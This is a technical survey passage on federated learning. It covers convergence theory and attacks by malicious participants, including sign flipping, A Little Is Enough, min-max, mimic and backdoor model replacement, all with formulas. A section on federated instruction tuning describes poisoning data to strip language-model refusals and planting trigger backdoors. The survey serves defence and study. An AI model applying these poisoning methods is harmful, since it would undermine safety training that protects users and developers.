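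This method can also fail to converge when participants hold different data. Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2026), in *A Tight Theory of Error Feedback Algorithms in Distributed Optimization*, constructed two participants with equal curvature and different optima for which the model alternates forever between two points, whatever the fixed step size. The construction assumes the worst allowed compression error in every round, and the jumps are small when the steps are small. With curvature 1, steps of 0.1 and compression errors of half a message's length, the model alternates between about 0.026 and −0.026, around a true optimum of 0.

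A later variant, EF21, compresses changes in the gradients instead. Each participant keeps an estimate $v_i$ of its own gradient, sends $m_i=C(\nabla F_i(w)-v_i)$ and adds $m_i$ to the estimate. The server uses the same messages to update its running average of the estimates, then uses that average to update the model. Near the optimum, the participants' gradients stay large but stop changing, so the messages and their errors shrink to zero. Thomsen and colleagues derived the best possible guarantee for EF21 on strongly convex losses and found that it does not depend on the number of participants. Their analysis assumes exact gradients and full participation. In a network with no server, the pattern of connections is another source of error.

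### When local steps are worth taking

A participant that computes H gradients per round can use them in two ways. Mini-batch SGD averages them into one accurate gradient, whereas local SGD (theorists' name for FedAvg) takes H successive steps with them.

Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, compare the two on convex losses. Let R be the number of rounds and D a bound on the distance from the starting point to the optimum. Without gradient noise and up to constant factors, the loss exceeds its minimum by these amounts:

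| Method and assumptions | Excess loss after R rounds |
|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD | $\frac{LD^2}{R}$ |
| Local SGD, limit on $G_*$ only | $\frac{LD^2}{R}+\frac{(LG_*^2D^4)^{1/3}}{R^{2/3}}$ |
| Local SGD, limits on $G_*$ and τ: upper bound | $\frac{LD^2}{HR}+\frac{(L\tau^2)^{1/3}D^2}{R^{2/3}}+\frac{(LG_*^2D^4)^{1/3}}{R^{2/3}}$ |
| Local SGD, limits on $G_*$ and τ: lower bound | $\frac{LD^2}{HR}+\min\left\{\frac{LD^2}{R},\frac{\tau D^2}{\sqrt R}\right\}+\min\left\{LD^2,\frac{G_*^2}{L},\frac{(LG_*^2D^4)^{1/3}}{R^{2/3}}\right\}$ |

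The guarantee in the second row is the best possible under that assumption. It includes the whole mini-batch error plus a penalty, so a limit on $G_*$ alone is never enough to prove that local steps help. A limit on τ changes this, because H then divides the first term. Earlier proofs of an advantage relied on the assumption that participants' gradients stay close for every model. For quadratic losses, this holds only if all participants' losses have the same curvature, which rules out the drift in the example.

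With noise of variance σ² in each gradient, Patel and colleagues' guarantee for local SGD is better than the one for mini-batch SGD when H is large and, up to constants,

$$\tau\lesssim\frac{L}{\sqrt R},\qquad G_*\lesssim\frac{LD}{\sqrt R},\qquad \sigma\lesssim LD\sqrt{\frac{H}{R}}.$$

Under the first condition, participants' curvatures may differ by about a tenth of L over 100 rounds, and by about a hundredth over 10,000 rounds. Local steps are therefore most useful early in a run or when participants hold similar data, as in language-model training where the organiser hands out the text. In the example, τ = 1.5 and L = 4, so the first condition fails after about seven rounds. This roughly matches the result that taking ten local steps per round fell behind taking one in round five.

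For strongly convex losses, *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) found that local SGD needs fewer rounds as participants' data become more alike, and only a constant number when the data are identical. Greater similarity does not reduce the number of rounds mini-batch SGD needs. None of these bounds covers deep networks, where FedAvg often does better than theory can explain.

### Telling drift from a bug

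In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier to flag anomalies in records from industrial and medical devices. All ten participants took part in each of the 20 rounds of FedAvg. Two of them held the medical data, in which 95% of records were anomalous, compared with about 47% of the other test records. When trained on pooled data, the model caught 99.3% of anomalies. When trained with FedAvg, it caught 53.0% overall and 29.0% in the medical records. Missed anomalies rose from 101 to 7,246, while false alarms fell from 484 to 14.

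The model still ranked records well, with an AUC (the probability that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal record) of 0.995 in both cases. But the scores of many anomalies had fallen below the fixed threshold of 0.5. Recalibrating the scores raised recall to 0.999 without retraining. On the medical records, however, the reported scores imply that the recalibrated model flagged nearly four in five normal records as anomalous and the pooled model about nine in ten, so the pooled model's high recall on those records is less impressive than it looks.

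Drift alone does not seem to explain the training log. Recall was 0.993 in round 4 and 0.373 in round 19. The parameters moved a distance of between 32 and 84 in each round, with no downward trend, although the final federated and pooled models were only about 70 apart. In the worked example, drift moves the model smoothly to a wrong point, where it stops. Continued jumps in a convex model with every participant present suggest that the steps are too large, that local training is noisy or that the code contains an error. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues attribute the jumps to differences in data, but they report no run with a single local step or with evenly mixed data that could separate these causes. Their record counts also don't match. One participant has 113 records in one table and 3,049 test records in another, so it is unclear how much weight each participant had in the average.

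An organiser can separate drift from a bug with a few checks:

1. Run one round with one local step, all data, all participants and no compression. The result must equal a gradient step on the pooled data, up to rounding. If it doesn't, the code has a bug, such as wrong weights or a missing participant. Where real data cannot be pooled, synthetic data will do.
2. Give every participant the same mix of public or synthetic data and train with the usual number of local steps. Drift should almost disappear, whereas a bug in the averaging will usually remain.
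3. Halve the step size or the number of local steps and train until the model settles again. In the example this moves the result from 6.04 to about 6.9, towards the right answer. A mislabelled dataset would not respond this way.
4. When the model stops improving, ask all participants for their full gradients at the current model and average them. At a true optimum the average is zero. At 6.04 it is −4.9, even though the model has stopped moving, which is the clearest sign of drift. With noisy gradients, the average has to be well above the noise to count.

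Participants can send large updates that cancel even when there is no drift. At the correct answer of 8, with one local step, the two participants still send −0.8 and +0.8 every round, and an attacker can hide a malicious update within that disagreement.

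## What malicious participants send

### Taking over a plain average

A participant who knows the other updates can set a plain average to any value, as in the example of the ten hospitals. The same is true of any weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_i u_i$ of the updates $u_i$. To make the result equal v, participant n solves for its own update:

$$u_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(v-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i u_i\Bigr).$$

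*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to prove that no weighted sum with non-zero weights tolerates even one Byzantine participant. Weighting participants by how much data they hold can make matters worse, because attackers can report larger datasets than they have (*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, 2025).

The false update is easy to spot, however. If 49 honest participants all send the gradient g and the fiftieth wants the average to be −g, it has to send −99g. Any check on the length of updates would catch this. Subtler attacks are less powerful but harder to detect.

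### False labels and reversed signs

Label flipping is data poisoning that changes only the labels. A common version numbers the L classes from 0 and replaces label l with L − 1 − l, so a handwritten 0 is labeled 9. The attack relies on the server not seeing the data. The resulting update is a real gradient of ordinary size, but a server with some clean test examples could notice that the update makes the model perform worse on them.

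Label flipping usually does little against a robust aggregation rule. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested it on handwritten digits with 20 of 100 participants malicious. The error rate rose from 6% to 7% when the server used the trimmed mean, and from 6% to 16% when it used the median.

A sign-flipping attacker computes an honest gradient and sends −λ times the result. If a share q of participants do this and the honest ones all send roughly g, the average is

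$$\bigl[1-(1+\lambda)q\bigr]\,g.$$

With q = 0.2 and λ = 1, each step is 60% of its proper size, so training slows down but still moves in the right direction. Reversing the step requires λ to exceed 4, which makes the false updates more than four times as long as the honest ones. Even at normal length, the false updates point away from most of the others, which is a clear warning sign when participants hold similar data but a much weaker one when honest gradients also conflict.

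### Staying within the honest spread

Honest updates differ from one another, and an attacker can hide in that variation. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) proposed an attack, now known by the same name, that does this. For each parameter, all malicious participants send μ − zσ (or μ + zσ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and z is just small enough that some honest values are even further from μ.

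Suppose 24 of 50 participants are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest participants beyond the false value. There are 26 honest participants, which leaves 24 of them on the near side. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function Φ, then

$$\Phi(z)=\frac{24}{26}\approx 0.923,\qquad z\approx 1.43.$$

In sorted order, the server then sees two honest values, 24 false ones and 24 honest ones, and the median is the false value.

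The first version of the paper gives z = 1.75 for the same example because it divides by all 50 participants: (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96. At that distance, only about one of the 26 honest participants would lie beyond the false value on average, but the attack needs two. A referee in the NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) wrote the fraction with only the honest participants in the denominator. The equivalent formula in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also gives 1.43.

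The permitted shift depends heavily on the number of attackers. With 10 malicious participants out of 50, Φ(z) is 24/40, so z is 0.25. With five out of 50, z is 0.08.

A shift of 1.43 standard deviations matters when honest gradients are noisy. If their mean is μ = 0.1 and their standard deviation is σ = 0.2, malicious participants send −0.19, and the median moves the parameter in the wrong direction. This error has the same direction every round, so it doesn't cancel over many rounds as honest noise does.

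Rules that compare whole updates by distance have a related weakness. If the honest errors in d parameters are independent, the squared distance is about 2dσ² between two honest updates and about (1 + z²)dσ² between a false update and an honest one. When z is below 1, the false update is therefore closer to a typical honest update than honest updates are to each other.

In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, 20% of participants were enough to cut accuracy on CIFAR10 by 50%. They argue that when everyone's data are similar, the attackers need no outside information because they can estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ from their own uncorrupted updates. A referee objected that the evaluation did not make clear whether the attackers used only this information. The server can see little evidence of the attack in a single round. Over many rounds, the malicious updates keep deviating in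 the same direction, which would help reveal the attack. Identical updates would also reveal it, but attackers can add small variations.

### Turning the step around

Robust rules typically guarantee that their output stays within some distance of the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, showed that this does not ensure that a training step lowers the loss. For that, the output must have a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two vectors point broadly the same way. Near an optimum the gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so an output can stay within the guaranteed distance and still point against the gradient.

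In one example, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest participant but has the opposite sign to the honest mean. With 13 honest participants and 12 malicious ones, this attack can reverse the median's expected direction when every component of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations.

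The false values in this example are large, so a separate length check would catch them, but the median itself does not depend on how far away they are. Xie and colleagues instead used small values against Krum, which keeps the one update closest to its neighbours. All attackers send the same short vector, −ε times the honest average. The copies are at distance zero from each other and not far from the honest updates, so Krum may select one. A defender can then recognise them only by their direction and by the fact that they are identical.

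### Optimising against the defence

An attacker who knows the server's aggregation rule can simulate it and search for the updates that do the most damage despite it. Fang and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker tries, in each round, to push the new model as far as possible against the direction in which honest training would have moved it. Against Krum, one malicious participant sends a model that moves every parameter the wrong way, and the others send near-copies to make it look well supported. Against the trimmed mean and the median, malicious participants send values just past the honest extremes on the harmful side.

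The following error rates are for neural networks trained by 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The server was given that number and used it to set its rule. The tissue images come from patients with colorectal cancer.

| Data and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Optimised, attackers see only their own devices | Optimised, attackers see everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
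| Digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Digits, median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Tissue images, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| Tissue images, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| Tissue images, median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Seeing the honest updates helped attackers less than one might expect. Attacks designed for one aggregation rule sometimes worked against another. Fang and colleagues also tried removing updates that raised the loss on a validation set as a defense. This stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but not the one designed for Krum.

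The min-max attack, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, does not require knowledge of the rule. Let ū be the average of the honest updates and p a harmful direction of length 1, such as the reverse of ū. The attackers send ū + γp with the largest γ that satisfies

$$\max_i\lVert \bar u+\gamma p-u_i\rVert\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert,$$

where i and j run over honest participants. The false update is then no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, so a check on distances has no reason to reject it.

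The attack is stronger when honest participants disagree more. Suppose each honest update lies a distance r from the honest average ū, in an unrelated direction. Two honest updates are then about 1.4r apart, and the condition allows γ up to about r. When the server averages the updates, the honest deviations largely cancel, but the malicious ones add up because they all point the same way. If a fifth of participants are malicious, they move the average by 0.2r, so they can reverse the average's direction only if r is more than five times the length of ū.

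This may explain why the evidence on min-max is mixed. *FedReview* (2024) found the attack ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence, because the false updates were too small to outweigh the honest ones. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which averages over many defences, accuracy on handwritten digits under min-max was 87.2% when participants held similar data and sent one gradient per round, but 27.6% when their data differed. On CIFAR-10 with several local steps per round, the attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

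### Copying an honest participant

In the mimic attack, all malicious participants send copies of the same honest participant's update. This exploits aggregation rules that favour the values with the most support. Suppose five honest participants send 1 and five send −1, so the average and the median are both 0. If one attacker copies a participant who sent 1, the median becomes 1, while the average rises only to 0.09.

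*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tested an attack in which malicious participants copy an honest participant's update. The task was recognizing handwritten digits, and 5 of 25 participants were malicious. All the aggregation rules stayed accurate when everyone held the same mix of digits. When participants held different digits, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.3% under Krum and from 90.8% to 64.3% under the median, but by only half a percentage point under plain averaging. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, because an honest participant sent the same update. It could detect exact duplicates but not tell which was the original, and attackers could disguise the copies with a little noise. The attackers do need to obtain the honest update in time to copy it.

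Subtlety has a price, as Zhang and colleagues' accuracy averages show. They cover many defences, two training methods, and both similar and differing data:

| Attack | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |
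| Fang and colleagues' attack | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Min-max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |

On photographs, random noise did as much damage as the optimised attack, and A Little Is Enough did almost none. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of A Little Is Enough to the small values of z that its formula produces. These results are averaged over defences that include weak ones, so they understate the advantage of a subtle attack against a server that already removes crude ones.

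### Backdoors

Backdoors affect only inputs the attacker has chosen. In BadNets, the simplest version in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, attackers add a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and change their labels. On average across the defences, the finished models gave about 74% of images with the trigger the wrong label the attacker intended. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 94.2% for digits and 69.7% for photographs, within two points of the accuracy without an attack.

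*How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al.) introduced model replacement, which uses averaging to plant a backdoor. The attacker starts from the server's model $w_t$ and trains a complete backdoored model X. Late in training, honest changes are small and partly cancel, so the attacker can ignore them and send n(X − $w_t$), and the average will come out close to X. One participant selected once may be enough. To look less suspicious, the attacker can penalize differences from a normal model during training, but the scaling still makes the update up to n times as long as the local change.

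Limiting the length of updates removes this advantage. If the server shortens any update longer than M to length M, one attacker among 100 participants can move the average by at most M/100 per round. Adding random noise can then mask the attacker's remaining influence. Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that these two measures together stopped simple backdoors.

Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with backdoors for rare inputs. An attacker might, for instance, add falsely labelled digits from historical handwriting to a modern dataset. Honest participants have few or no such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error. The attackers also keep their own updates within the permitted length during training, so the server does not shorten them. Such a backdoor affects few inputs, but it needs no artificial trigger, because anyone who writes in the old style would set it off.

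Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that limiting the length of updates is not enough on its own. Across seven attacks on digit classification, most of them backdoors, the average success rate was 76.7% under plain averaging and 75.6% with clipped updates. All participants took part in every round, so the attackers could add many small contributions and did not need one large update. FLAME, which filters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, reduced the rate to 22.2%. Clipping worked much better against the untargeted attacks described earlier, which used realistic numbers of attackers, but that result does not carry over to backdoors.

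### How long backdoors last

A backdoor stays in the model after the attackers are removed, and fades only if honest training changes the parameters that hold it. In the simple text model with one parameter per word, honest updates soon correct the trigger's parameter if the trigger is a common word. But if no honest participant uses that word, the gradient for its parameter is always zero and the backdoor never fades.

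Neurotoxin, an attack in the benchmark, applies this principle by mainly changing parameters that honest updates rarely touch. Later attacks last longer. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) included malicious participants for the first 400 rounds of training on photographs and then removed them, with the server using FLAME throughout. The BadNets and Neurotoxin backdoors gradually weakened, but the study's own attack, which adapts its trigger during training, kept a high success rate.

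In *SPA* (2025), three malicious participants planted a backdoor between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. With no defence in place, it still worked more than 90% of the time when the experiment ended some 900 rounds later. The attack makes triggered inputs resemble the target class in the model's internal representation, rather than forcing the model to learn something that contradicts honest data, so honest updates are less likely to undo the change. *DOPA* (2025) reports a success rate close to 100% with a single malicious participant, over 2,000 rounds against several defences and for up to 1,200 rounds against the trimmed mean.

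In tests on federated surveillance systems, *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that a backdoor's success rate could level off and remain substantial. A stable model may therefore still contain a backdoor, and further rounds with only honest participants may not remove it. An operator who discovers an attack late may have to return to a model saved before it began.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers fine-tune a general language model on example requests and answers so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. If several organisations do this together, a malicious one can weaken the refusals. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), malicious participants followed the training procedure correctly but replaced their data with examples of complying with harmful requests, which a program could generate without human effort. The shared model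 became much less safe, and the server could hardly distinguish the malicious updates from honest ones.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when none of the new examples are harmful, according to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which deals with centralised fine-tuning. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which ten harmful examples, repeated five times, compromised one of OpenAI's GPT models for less than $0.20. In a federated run, honest examples would dilute those ten. A server that finds its model less safe after a round can't conclude that someone attacked it, because specialised medical or legal data might have had the same effect.

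One malicious participant can easily supply as large a share of poisoned data as attacks on centralised fine-tuning use. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates attacks that poison between 1% and 10% of the examples. One of them, BackdoorUnalign, aims to switch off a model's safety training with a trigger, and needs that trigger in only 20 of 440 examples, or 4.5%. If 20 participants hold equal amounts of data and take one local step per round, averaging their updates is equivalent to training on the pooled data, so a participant whose examples are all poisoned poisons 5% of the total. Taking several local steps changes the calculation, but the share stays within the same order of magnitude.

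A percentage may not be the right measure for every kind of poisoning. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of model size. That result concerns centralised pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text, and does not establish how many malicious participants a federated run can tolerate.

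Attackers can also exploit a model's safety training to make it refuse legitimate requests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes using such refusals to inject bias. A safety test that checks only for harmful answers would miss a model that wrongly refuses to help some people.

The 2024 study proposed repairing the shared model after federated training, without having to identify the attackers. The server uses a language model to generate examples of safe behaviour and fine-tunes the shared model on them. This restored much of the lost safety in the study's experiments. The method is compatible with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, because the server works only on the finished model. It addresses a general loss of refusals, but a backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to remove because the server does not know which inputs its examples would have to cover.

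## Choosing a rule for combining updates

The server's main defence is its aggregation rule. Some rules use the length of each update, some treat each parameter separately, and some use the distances between whole updates. They also differ in how much computation they need and how many attackers they tolerate.

Suppose seven participants train a single parameter. The five honest ones send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the right answer is their mean, 1.0. The other two are malicious. In a crude attack, both send −10, which lowers the plain average to −2.14. In a subtle attack, both send 0.8, the same value one honest participant sends.

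### The rules step by step

Norm bounding multiplies every update longer than a limit τ by τ divided by its length, and then averages. With τ = 1.2, each −10 becomes −1.2 and the average is 0.37. If no honest update exceeds the limit, f attackers can move the average by at most 2τf/n. That is 0.2% of τ when one participant in a thousand is malicious, but 57% of τ when two in seven are. The server's work grows with dn, as it does for a plain average, because the server has to read n vectors of d numbers. (The production study's table left out the factor n for the simplest rules.)

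The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values for each parameter separately. It gives 0.9 under both attacks, and the result stays between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the two attackers send. It tolerates any f below n/2 and does not need f as an input. The computation again grows with dn.

For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. Under both attacks it keeps 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so it also gives 0.9. It tolerates f below n/2. Sorting raises the computation to dn log n.

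The geometric median is the point in d dimensions with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. Because the distances are not squared, a very remote update pulls on the result no harder than a nearby one. The server starts with a guess, averages the updates with weights inversely proportional to their distance from it, and repeats with that average as the new guess. Each pass takes about dn operations, and a few passes are usually enough. With one parameter, the result is the ordinary median, 0.9. The rule tolerates any f below n/2.

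Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, returns one of the updates it receives. It might seem enough to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two attackers can defeat that. If one sends −100 in the example and the other −15.8, the average of all seven values is −15.8, and no point has a smaller sum of squared distances than the average. Krum therefore leaves distant updates out of the sum:

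1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. Score each update by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. Return the update with the lowest score.

Under the subtle attack, each of the three updates of 0.8 scores 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 0.9 scores 0.03, so Krum returns the attackers' 0.8. Under the crude attack, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06 and Krum returns one of them.

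The rule requires n > 2f + 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) counts one more neighbour, which extends the range to any f below n/2. This also changes the outcome of the subtle attack. Now 0.8 scores 0.05 and 0.9 scores 0.04, so the rule returns 0.9. Both versions compare all pairs of updates, so the work grows with dn². With 1,000 participants, that is roughly 500 times the work of averaging.

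Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, usually with m = n − f. With m = 5 and the extra neighbour, it keeps the five honest updates under the crude attack and returns 1.0. Under the subtle attack, it keeps both false updates, drops 1.1 and 1.2, and returns 0.86. Implementations differ. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a version that runs Krum repeatedly on the remaining updates, while Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, average the updates closest to Krum's first choice.

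Distance-based rules also let an attacker make a large change to one parameter. In a model with d parameters, honest updates with independent errors lie about σ√(2d) apart, where σ is the standard deviation in each parameter. An attacker can therefore send the honest average with one parameter changed by σ√d, or 1,000 standard deviations in a model with a million parameters, and this update will be about as far from the honest updates as they are from each other.

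Bulyan closes this gap in two stages. It first applies Krum repeatedly, selecting one update at a time from those remaining, until it has n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so two attackers require at least 11 participants, more than the example has. Its computation grows with dn².

Centred clipping limits how far each update may lie from a reference point v, rather than from zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start with the previous round's result as v and compute

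$$v\leftarrow v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i-v\rVert}\right),$$

once or several times. With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.2, one step gives 0.94 under either attack. From a bad starting point, v = 0, one step under the crude attack reaches only 0.09, so the server has to repeat it. Each step costs about dn. The proof covers up to 10% malicious participants and guarantees little near that limit, because each step is then certain to remove only 3% of the part of the error bound that comes from a bad start. In experiments the rule coped with larger shares.

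| Rule | Both attackers send −10 | Both attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.14 | 0.94 |
| Norm bounding, τ = 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Median or geometric median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Krum, original | 0.90, 1.00 or 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Centred clipping, one step from 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Every robust rule does better than the plain average under the crude attack, but under the subtle attack the plain average comes closer to 1.0 than the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. Robust rules limit the harm but do not remove it. If honest gradients keep the same spread near the optimum, two attackers can hold the median 0.1 below the honest mean, so training stops where the honest mean is 0.1 instead of 0.

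Some rules give poor results even without an attacker. If gradients follow a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ above 1, their mean is 1.5 but their median is 1.26, and adding participants does not close this gap. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 honest participants, computing each gradient from a single image. All participants had the same mix of data, in which each digit was half as common as the one before. The median, the geometric median and Krum never exceeded 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits, because gradients from rarer digits looked like outliers.

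Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. However, under the paper's default settings, the trimmed mean trims only in proportion to the actual share of attackers, which was zero here, so it would have been an ordinary average.

### A common measure of robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an aggregation rule A (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates and every set S of n − f of them,

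$$\lVert A(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\rVert^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar u_S$ is the average over S. The condition covers every S because the server does not know who is honest. Whoever it is, the squared error must be at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the example that variance is 0.02. The median's squared error is 0.01, half the variance, and Krum's under the subtle attack is 0.04, twice the variance. The plain average has no finite κ, because attackers can make its error as large as they like.

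No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f participants send 0 and f send 1. If the honest participants are those who sent 0, their variance is zero and the rule must return 0. But the inputs would be the same if f of the participants who sent 0 were malicious and everyone who sent 1 were honest, so the rule would still return 0. The honest mean would then be f/(n − f), and dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives f/(n − 2f). With two attackers among seven participants, this is 2/3.

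Norm bounding has no finite κ either, because attackers' clipped updates still shift the average when all honest participants send the same update. Its good results in the production study depended on f/n being very small.

The definition is useful because κ enters directly into a convergence guarantee. If participants send exact gradients, the server takes steps of size 1/L and it finally returns the model at which the combined gradient was shortest, then

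$$\lVert\nabla F_{\mathrm{honest}}(\hat w)\rVert^2\;\le\;4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,\bigl(F_{\mathrm{honest}}(w_0)-F^*\bigr)}{T}.$$

Here T is the number of rounds, L the largest curvature, F* the lowest possible honest loss and G the heterogeneity. The second term shrinks to zero as T grows. The first remains because the combined update is guaranteed to point in roughly the right direction only while the honest gradient's squared length exceeds κG². Below that level, attackers may be able to reverse the update, as in the step-reversing attacks.

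Blanchard and colleagues' earlier condition, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, required the rule's expected output to point broadly along the true gradient g and limited how widely the output could vary. They could prove this for Krum only when g is much longer than the typical noise vector. By their formula, 25 participants with 5 attackers need a gradient more than 11 times as long as the noise. Larger batches reduce the noise, but this requirement must fail near an optimum because the gradient shrinks. Their condition also assumed that honest gradients all come from the same distribution. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* instead bounded the error by the largest distance between two honest updates, which one unusual participant can inflate. (f, κ)-robustness uses the average spread, needs no assumption about noise and gives each rule a number, κ.

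Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Multi-Krum had no such guarantee until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave one. A rule that satisfies the definition for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so the paper defines κ* as the smallest κ that holds for a rule. The guarantees below combine the paper's results with those of Allouah and colleagues.

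| Rule | Proven upper limit on κ* | With n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$ | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$ | 2.62 |
| Median or geometric median | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 5.06 |
| Krum | $(1+\sqrt2)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.56 |

For these numbers, no rule can have a κ* below 0.125. Bareilles and colleagues constructed cases showing that Krum's κ* is at least 1.20, so Krum is worse than the trimmed mean by this measure. Multi-Krum's κ* is between 0.5 and 2.62, so we can't tell whether it beats the trimmed mean. The upper limit is probably too high, because its formula gives 1 when f = 0, even though Multi-Krum is then a plain average and makes no error.

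### Using memory against attackers who hide in noise

Attacks such as A Little Is Enough stay within the noise of honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can defeat such attacks if it handles each round in isolation. If a method does not track who sent which update, its loss can stay above the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ however long it trains, where δ is the share of malicious participants, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is the smallest curvature.

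Suppose that in every round 10 of 100 participants send a gradient of 10 and the others send 0. All of them may be honest, each with a one-in-ten chance of drawing a rare example whose gradient is 10, and then the right average is 1. Or the ten may be attackers who always send 10, and then the right average is 0. A single round looks the same in both cases. Many rounds distinguish them, because honest participants would each send a 10 now and then, whereas with attackers the same ten participants would send it every time.

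Participant-side momentum makes this difference visible without requiring the server to keep records. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients,

$$m_i\leftarrow\beta m_i+(1-\beta)g_i,$$

and the server applies a robust rule to these averages. In the example above, honest participants who occasionally draw a 10 would all send values around 1. If the tens came from attackers, the honest participants would send 0 and the attackers would stand out.

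Karimireddy and colleagues give the reduction in honest variance as a factor of about 1 − β. For independent noise around a nearly constant gradient, the exact long-run factor is (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99.

With β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 23% of its former value. In the earlier example from A Little Is Enough, the honest mean was 0.1 and attackers reversed the median's direction by sending −0.19. The standard deviation there would fall from 0.2 to 0.046. Under the same formula, the attackers would now send 0.1 − 1.43 × 0.046 = 0.03, which has the same sign as the honest mean. A value of −0.19 would be more than six standard deviations from that mean.

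Server momentum does not have this effect, because it smooths the combined update after the attackers have influenced it. Smoothing does not remove an error that points the same way every round.

When all participants have the same kind of data, Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee with momentum is that the average squared gradient falls roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}.$$

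The error now shrinks towards zero as T grows. Adding participants reduces the 1/n term but not δ, so if 10% of participants are malicious, going far beyond ten participants barely improves this bound. A long memory requires small steps, because old gradients are useful only if the model has not moved far since they were computed.

In tests on CIFAR10 with 25 participants, momentum generally improved all the rules, and centred clipping did best in almost all the tests. Five of the participants were malicious, except in the tests of inner-product manipulation, where 11 were.

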